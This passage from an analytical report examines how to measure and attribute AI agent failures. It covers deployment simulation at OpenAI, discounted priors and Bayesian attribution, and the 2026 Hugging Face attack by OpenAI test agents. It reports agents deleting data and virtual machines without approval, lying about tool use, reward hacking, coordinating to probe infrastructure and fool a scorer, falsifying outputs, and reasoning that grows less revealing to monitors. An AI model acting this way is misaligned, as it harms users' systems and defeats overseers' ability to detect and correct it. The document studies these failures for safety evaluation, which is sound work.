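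Differences between deployments can also create a trend in the failure rate even when the model hasn't changed. In an invented example, an agent with permission to delete data does so wrongly once in 1,000 runs, and an agent without permission never does.

| | Runs with permission to delete | Other runs | Wrongful deletions | Rate for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
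| Second month, same model | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Second month, model half as likely to delete | 40,000 | 60,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |

In the second row the failure rate quadruples because customers have become more trusting. In the third row the overall rate doubles even though the new model is safer wherever it has permission to delete. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect a related effect on severity, with the same propensity to misbehave causing much worse harm as people entrust agents with more important tasks and resources.

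Counting only the runs in which a deletion was possible removes the false trend in the table, but permission isn't the only condition that matters. Of the 40,000 runs with permission, perhaps 2,000 involved a live database. Perhaps 100 of those ran into a credential mismatch, and in five of the 100 the cloud provider would also have erased the backups without asking for confirmation. These five runs are the most like the one at PocketOS. Even if none of them ended in a deletion, the true rate in that situation could be as high as 45%, so the developer's 100,000 runs provide almost no evidence about it.

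Another drawback of counting opportunities is that an agent creates some of them itself. Suppose that one version stops and asks the user when a credential fails. In a month it gets into 100 situations where it could delete something important, and it does so in 10 of them. Its successor looks for another credential instead, gets into 400 such situations in a month, and deletes something in 20. The successor's failure rate per opportunity is half as high, even though its users lose something important twice as often. An investigator who is worried about the habit of looking for other credentials would miss its effect by dividing by opportunities.

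Deployments can be compared without being identical, just as Californian cars can be compared even though they drive in different traffic and weather. Many customers leave a product's default instructions and tools in place, so a popular coding agent may have many users whose deployment configurations differ only slightly. A developer could also estimate how much each permission or tool changes the failure rate if it had enough failures and records of how each customer had set up the agent. It couldn't do this with only three or four deletions to explain and dozens of differences between the configurations.

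The right denominator depends on the kind of failure. A chatbot's reply to a suicidal user depends mainly on the model and the conversation, at least within one product, so the number of such conversations is a reasonable denominator. Whether an agent deletes a database depends on what the customer allowed it to access, so a model-wide rate would mostly count runs in which deletion was impossible.

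## Does the record of one model version predict the next?

An agent that runs 1,000 times a day can't produce enough evidence about a rare failure in the few weeks before its developer releases a new model. But if the new version fails about as often as the old one, the operator can keep using the old record. OpenAI has published data that help show how often failure rates stay similar between versions.

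Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model misbehaved in real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, June 2026). The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for five kinds of disallowed content.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
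| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

GPT-5's record on self-harm was a good guide to the next two versions and a fair guide to GPT-5.4. Its record on harassment was out of date after one release, but GPT-5.1's record was a good guide to later versions. The rate of hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. The rate of extremist content changed most, though such content is so rare that chance probably explains part of the change. Someone who knew only the GPT-5 figures couldn't have predicted which behaviours would stay stable.

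### Replaying old conversations

Developers usually test a new model on prompts chosen for their difficulty. These tests reveal weaknesses, but not how often those weaknesses will matter in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers that August's updates, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in a deliberately difficult test with simulated users who talked about self-harm. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model online.

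Williams and colleagues instead used deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past real conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave once released. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they took these steps:

1. They chose user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one, they kept the conversation up to that message and deleted everything after it.
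2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, using software meant to resemble ChatGPT's.
3. They ran an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet catalogued.
4. They had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade each reply against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehaviour. The proportion of replies it flagged was the forecast.
5. After the release, they applied the same grading to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

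The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Deployment simulation avoids some of the problems with incident counts. The researchers know how many replies they graded, so they have a denominator. They can also give two versions the same conversations, so a difference between the versions can't be due to a change in what people use ChatGPT for. Climate scientists do something similar when they run the same climate model with and without human emissions.

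The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier versions. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, software built on OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with attached files, so the results are mostly about ordinary chat. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mainly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool.

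The forecasts for the earlier versions were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They tested the new forecasts, which were therefore blind but made after the release.

### Comparison with assuming no change

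OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of model version and type of misbehaviour. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 knowingly presented false information as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates used without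 any simulation. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

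The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. For lying about tools, the simulation predicted 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, while GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 and the actual rate was 322, so GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was much closer. The researchers first recorded the 268 as 74 by mistake, which made the simulation look better than it was.

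Simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive versions. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, whereas OpenAI's tests with challenging prompts got it right in seven. For GPT-5.4, simulation also estimated the new rate better than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

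A developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change by that much. When small changes are included, simulation got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts got it right in 16. Assuming no change is also bound to look bad when the behaviours were selected because they changed. Even so, a method that usually detects large changes helps anyone who wants to reuse an old record. An operator has some reason to keep relying on the old rate if simulation shows little difference, but should be wary if it shows a large one.

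### Calculator hacking

Some misbehaviour has no record in earlier versions. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Their automated audit found it in a retrospective simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

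The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new behaviours. The researchers calculated that it would probably have detected any new behaviour occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

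To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between this replay and reality must come from chance or flaws in the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same. The forecast error then has two parts:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, and the second measures the realism of the simulation. The two can partly cancel out. The largest errors came mostly from poor realism. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

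The first ratio is small, which suggests that people didn't talk to GPT-5.4 very differently from GPT-5.2, at least in ways that affected these behaviours. Old conversations are therefore useful for predicting how a new chat model will behave, even when the old model's failure rate is not.

### Changes within one version

The failure rate of a single version also varies. Williams and colleagues compared rates from different weeks of the same deployment and found that the median variation was larger than the median variation between adjacent versions. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between versions was larger.

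Some of the variation within a deployment had causes other than the model's weights, such as OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions to the models during the period. Chance may also have contributed. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from samples of that size, a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear less than once a week on average, and its rate would vary from week to week even if nothing had changed.

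An old record can therefore go out of date between releases as well as at a release. The last few weeks of GPT-5.2 may be a better guide to the first weeks of GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.2's whole record, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations. But that leaves fewer conversations to learn from, and there were already too few to learn about rare failures.

### Coding agents

A chat reply is easy to replay because it mostly depends on the text before it. A coding agent is harder to replay because it also reads files, calls outside services and changes things as it works. Replaying the PocketOS run with a new model would require a copy of the company's files and a convincing simulation of Railway, its cloud provider. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems could cause the deletion that the test is meant to predict.

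Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. To test its realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this extra information. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The test used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own staff.

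OpenAI has since used the method for three releases and reported the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Its monitor classifies misaligned behaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

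According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the level 3 rate was 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.5 had slightly more low-level misbehaviour. In the GPT-5.6 system card that July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and that monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

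OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, but the reduction was similar when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness.

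However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A company with a setup like PocketOS's, where the trouble began with a credential mismatch, might care more about this than about the overall improvement. An operator can't infer from a fall in total flags that the particular failure they fear has become rarer.

These comparisons are also hard to join into one long record. OpenAI's severity levels changed between system cards, and the number of categories it tracks rose from six to 11 for Astra. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in ChatGPT would count as harassment before other safeguards acted on them, but by July it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the actual rates infeasible. To compare failure rates over time, developers therefore need to keep the old measurement method as well as the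 old model.

### Old public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay recent ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

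The WildChat conversations were two to three years old but still informative. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, with three models, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. About 64% of the time, the WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more.

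GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in the WildChat replays and in real use. The WildChat conversations are much older than the model, so this behaviour seems to depend mainly on the model and not on recent changes in how people use it.

Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large for six categories they associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background, as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. It is still plausible that the predictions were worse for these six, because the WildChat conversations offer few opportunities to misuse a tool. About two thirds of them have no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

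Outsiders can use WildChat to compare models from different companies, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 15 models from four developers. But they could check predicted rates against real use only for OpenAI's models, because they lacked the other companies' private data.

### How much should the old record count?

An operator who can't run a simulation may have only two failure counts, one for each version. Suppose the old version failed 20 times in 1 million uses, or 2 per 100,000, and the new version has failed 6 times in its first 100,000. Ignoring the old record discards most of the evidence, but counting it in full assumes that the failure rate hasn't changed.

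A compromise is to give each old use a weight w between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a discounted or power prior. The estimated failure rate of the new version is then

(new failures + w × old failures + ½) / (new uses + w × old uses + 1)

The ½ and the 1 come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point when little is known about a probability. Williams and colleagues use the same adjustment so that a sample without failures doesn't produce a forecast of exactly zero.

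| Weight of the old record | Estimate per 100,000 uses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 2.5 to 12.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.25 | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.4 |

With a weight of 0.1, the million old uses count as much as 100,000 new ones. Full weight gives the narrowest interval, but only because it assumes that the two versions have the same failure rate. If they don't, the interval is misleadingly precise.

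The right weight depends on how much failure rates usually change between versions. Suppose they typically change by a factor of k, and are as likely to rise as to fall. A reasonable weight is then roughly

w = 1 / [1 + old failures × (ln k)²]

The weight shrinks the old record until its uncertainty from chance alone equals its original uncertainty plus the uncertainty from the change of version. If rates typically double or halve between versions, k is 2, and the weight for a record with 20 failures is about 0.09. Each use in a larger record should get a smaller weight, because collecting more old data doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what changed.

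k is hard to estimate because four versions, as in OpenAI's study, provide only three changes. Suppose the estimate of k from these changes is 2. If the logarithms of the changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for k runs from about 1.5 to 13. Across that interval, the weight falls from 0.24 to 0.007 and the estimated failure rate rises from 3.3 to 6.2 per 100,000, so the operator still has to guess the weight to estimate the failure rate.

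More releases would narrow the interval for k somewhat. The eight Opus versions from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 provide seven changes, which would narrow it to between 1.6 and 4.1. But if a developer releases versions more often, each one has less time to produce the failures needed to measure its rate. The earliest changes may also be a poor guide to the latest one if the developer has since altered its training methods.

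Using all 20 kinds of misbehaviour would provide 60 changes instead of three. However, a single change in training can affect many behaviours, so these aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence. The behaviours also differ in how stable they are. An operator worried about deleted databases would have to decide whether these deletions are more like unsafe help with self-harm, which barely changed for three versions, or like hateful content, which kept changing.

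If the failure rate hadn't changed, the new version would have had six or more of the 26 failures only about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that the rate did change, which favours a low weight. But an operator who tracked 20 unrelated kinds of failure would have about a 40% chance of seeing a difference this large in at least one of them, even if none of the rates had changed.

### Adding up Waymo's miles

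Self-driving car researchers often give data from older software versions the same weight as data from the current one. For instance, the study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles calculated crash rates for the whole period, although Waymo updates its software regularly. Whether this is justified depends on what the rate is used for.

Adding up those miles across releases gives a correct average for how safe the service was, even if some releases were much worse than others. Using that average to predict the safety of the next release also requires assuming that the new software will be about as safe as the old.

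There are some reasons to accept that assumption for cars. The task and the definition of a crash stay much the same from one release to the next. A company also has strong reasons to test an update against the previous software before putting passengers in the car. If it rejects updates that seem more dangerous, and its tests can detect the kinds of crash that matter, the old version's crash rate may be a cautious estimate for the new one.

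The pooled crash rate would rise only slowly after a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 14 crashes in 7 million miles, or 2 per million, and an update doubles the rate. After another million miles, there would be about four more crashes, and the pooled rate would rise only to about 2.25 per million. Even someone who looked at the new miles separately and treated five or more crashes as a warning would have only about a 37% chance of noticing the change.

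For AI models, it is harder to assume that each release is at least as safe as the last. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even though its simulations had found more misaligned behaviour in coding tasks than with their predecessors. It judged the absolute rates to be low, and a more capable model may be worth some extra risk to its users. But an operator can't treat the old version's failure rate as an upper limit for the new one. People also give more capable agents longer tasks and broader permissions, whereas a taxi drives on the same streets after a software update.

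### Failures that simulation would miss

Deployment simulation can't replace a long record for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says that in their experiments, the method couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

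The researchers suggest replaying a disproportionate number of risky conversations and then correcting for the selection. Suppose the catastrophe occurs only in a risky type that makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations. Its rate within that type is then 1 in 10,000, so replaying 100,000 risky conversations would produce about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the researchers already know which conversations are risky, and it would miss a catastrophe that began with an ordinary request.

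New abilities are another problem, since old conversations can't show what people will do with a tool that didn't exist yet. If a new version can manage a company's cloud account and the old one couldn't, none of the old openings will contain a request to manage one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results from the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

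Developers also hold the best data, and most of the evidence that simulation works comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, using its own graders. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI model acting as a judge may favour other OpenAI models over competitors' models. They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

The graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive, so a new version can appear to improve because its reasoning has become less revealing. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI thinks its monitor could still recognise many highly destructive actions without the reasoning, but subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. The 53% reduction in severe flags could therefore be partly due to the monitor missing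 misbehaviour it would previously have detected.

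## Can a single failure be attributed without a base rate?

When a failure is too rare or too new to count, investigators have to rely on the evidence about that one event. Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence can take them. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if misalignment caused the failure, divided by its probability if ordinary error did. Suppose an agent's transcript contains evidence that is five times as likely under misalignment as under ordinary error. Someone who thinks misalignment causes 1% of such failures starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends with 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Someone who thinks it causes 30% starts with 3 to 7 and ends with 15 to 7, or about 68%.

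Two people can agree about the evidence and both reason correctly, yet one may call the failure a mistake and the other misalignment because they assume different base rates. The base rate here is the share of failures of this kind that misalignment causes. Nobody has measured it for coding agents, so well-informed people can start from very different estimates.

Stronger evidence narrows the gap:

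| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 68% |
| 50 | 34% | 96% |
| 500 | 83% | 99.5% |

A single failure can therefore be attributed without a base rate if the evidence is strong enough that people with different prior beliefs would reach much the same answer. When the evidence is weaker, two opposite mistakes are easy to make without a base rate.

One mistake is to explain away every incident by judging it on its own. Suppose a developer starts with a 1% probability that a particular model tends to put finishing a task above its user's instructions. Three independent incidents, each five times as likely if the model has this tendency, should raise that probability to about 56%. If the developer goes back to 1% before assessing each incident, they will get about 5% each time and conclude that nothing is wrong.

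The other mistake is to read too much into one incident. If a transcript is five times likelier under misalignment than under ordinary error, the probability of misalignment is five in six, or 83%, only if the two were equally likely to begin with. People also tend to publish the worst transcripts. If ordinary error produces an alarming transcript once in 100,000 runs, ten million runs will produce about 100 of them, each striking by itself.

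### Stopping and restarting a drug

Doctors often have to judge whether a drug harmed one particular patient. A common aid is the Naranjo scale, a checklist from 1981 that gives points for the answers to ten questions. These are six of them:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped, or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
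| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it get worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Do earlier reports establish that the drug can cause it? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means "probably", 1 to 4 "possibly", and anything lower is "doubtful". A rash that appears after the first dose, clears up when the patient stops and has no other apparent cause scores 5. If it returns when the patient restarts the drug, it scores 7.

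Restarting a drug is especially informative because coincidence can't easily explain a rash that comes, goes and comes back in step with the drug. It also requires no comparison group, since doctors observe the same patient on and off the drug. But doctors seldom restart a drug that may have caused serious harm, and stopping one reveals little when the harm is permanent, such as the damage from a heart attack.

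The points are set by convention, so a score can't be converted into a likelihood ratio. The question about earlier reports also draws on evidence from other patients. An investigator of a new AI model would usually have to leave that question blank.

### Running the same model again

AI developers can investigate a single failure much more thoroughly than doctors can. If a developer has kept the model and a good record of the situation, it can re-run the model in that situation hundreds of times with one thing changed. This is like restarting a drug in hundreds of identical patients, none of whom remembers the earlier attempts. Re-runs can also quantify the storyline approach from climate science, in which researchers ask how a known factor altered one event.

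Suppose a developer built a copy of PocketOS's systems and ran the same agent in it 200 times under each of four conditions. The results here are invented.

| Situation | Deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 40 |
| The volume carries a clear label saying it is live | 4 |
| The agent has working credentials | 0 |
| The developer removes the rule against destructive commands | 42 |

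Labelling the volume reduces deletions from 40 to 4, an excess fraction of 0.9. This points to misunderstanding, because about nine in ten of the deletions in this situation would have happened because the agent didn't know what it was deleting. If the agent had deleted the labelled volume just as often, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation. The last row suggests that the rule had little or no effect on the agent.

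The developer has in effect created a background rate for one situation. It still has no version of the agent known to be free of misaligned aims, but the test doesn't require one. The developer can instead change what the agent knows or stands to gain, because an agent that misunderstood should respond differently to those changes than a misaligned one.

As with any excess fraction, the 0.9 doesn't show whether the original deletion at PocketOS was one that a label would have prevented.

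### The GPT-4o rollback

Replacing a model can be a test of this kind. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

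The timing of the complaints pointed to the update, and restoring the old version was equivalent to stopping the drug. Mostly the same people were using the same product throughout, so a change in users was unlikely to explain the complaints. Rapid turnover helped by producing a sharp contrast between two versions within a week. The test also depended on the behaviour being common enough to notice within days and on OpenAI still having the old version, neither of which can be taken for granted.

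The rollback showed less about why the update had this effect. According to OpenAI's account that May, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that several changes that each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. To test this, it would have to retrain the model without each change in turn, which takes far more computation than re-running a finished model. The change to the instructions also makes the rollback harder to interpret, since it could have produced some of the improvement before the old version returned.

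### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented attempt to attribute a single AI failure concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

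Everyone accepts that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but people disagree about what kind of failure it was. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, but still concludes that the agents were misaligned. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) calls it the most severe example of misalignment so far. The blogger Zvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that many people still thought it was a marketing stunt.

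Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research wrote the other after an investigation at OpenAI's offices.

#### OpenAI's explanation

In its report, OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. OpenAI describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents that drew the model away from its goal.

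Its evidence consists largely of comparisons. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones therefore came up about 47 times as often:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board, much as a drug reaction may get worse at a higher dose.

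OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning and actions of models during training for earlier signs of the behaviour. It found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which would have reinforced it.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is the closest either report comes to a re-run with something changed, but the software and instructions changed together, so it's unclear which mattered. OpenAI doesn't name the model when it describes the result, and it had stopped all use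 of the main research model by 25 July, so the test may have used a different one.

A ratio of 47 corresponds to an excess fraction of about 98%, and a hundredfold reduction to 99%. The two comparisons measure different outcomes, but from either one alone, we would attribute almost everything to one factor. As with the 2010 influenza vaccine, we would expect this if the harm required a combination of causes.

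The word "outlier" is harder to justify because it implies that these circumstances are rare. Impossible tasks were a routine part of this test, and ExploitGym's developers put them at 30–40% of the total. OpenAI's training reviews also show that related behaviour was becoming more common before July. Although the attack was unusual in scale, the tendencies behind it may not have been unusual.

#### What the agents wanted

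Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied mainly on what the agents had written. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

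The agents could already produce the correct answers without using the specified flaw. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the flaw, so they wanted to find out how to fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI used no such scorer and would have accepted the answers.

The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several. The most common were:

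| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |

When the AI system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues think these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

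OpenAI's report, by contrast, describes the agents as trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Both motives amount to passing the test without doing the task, but the difference matters for prevention, because removing the answers from the internet would do little to stop agents that are looking for the scorer. OpenAI could help settle the question by re-running the test, telling the agents truthfully that nothing would read their transcripts, and seeing whether they still attacked.

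The evidence is much stronger that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that thought the attack was part of its task would be very unlikely to write this, so the likelihood ratio is high and the prior probability matters little. It is less certain how many agents understood this. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of the task. Even if they checked 30, up to about 10% of the agents could have thought so.

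Both misalignment and an ordinary mistake contributed to the attack, so attributing it to only one would be misleading. The agents' willingness to exceed their instructions made the attack possible, and a false belief about the scorer gave them a reason for it. If they had known how the scorer worked, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

The reports also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI found that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be right only if the graders and monitors use different records. The reports agree that the agents were trying to deceive automated scorers and rarely, if ever, thought about deceiving people.

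It is unclear how far the conclusion applies beyond this event. OpenAI's phrase "outlier scenario" suggests not very far. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Both had seen much of the same evidence. They differ largely on how often such tendencies would appear in other situations, and evidence from one incident can't settle that.

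#### Six days on site

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and its agreement with the investigators covered seven questions. These did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that a full investigation should cover all three, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

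More data changed the findings considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, after four days of work, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, and only then discovered the falsified outputs.

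Even the larger set included only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators couldn't compare those that found the board with those that didn't. Their evidence is therefore good for showing what the participants were thinking, but weaker for showing what made them different from the other agents.

The falsified outputs they noticed were small, obvious experiments. They can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to notice. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

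The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that Sol was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. This is a serious weakness in a study of motives, because an analyst that accepts its subjects' explanations will tend to make them look more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

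They also had no access to the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could read what the agents had done, but couldn't test what the same agents would have done under different conditions.

### Rates made on demand

Repeated trials can supply some of the frequencies that a single incident lacks. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber challenges 122 times with several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reports that AISI had not anticipated such severe behaviour. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

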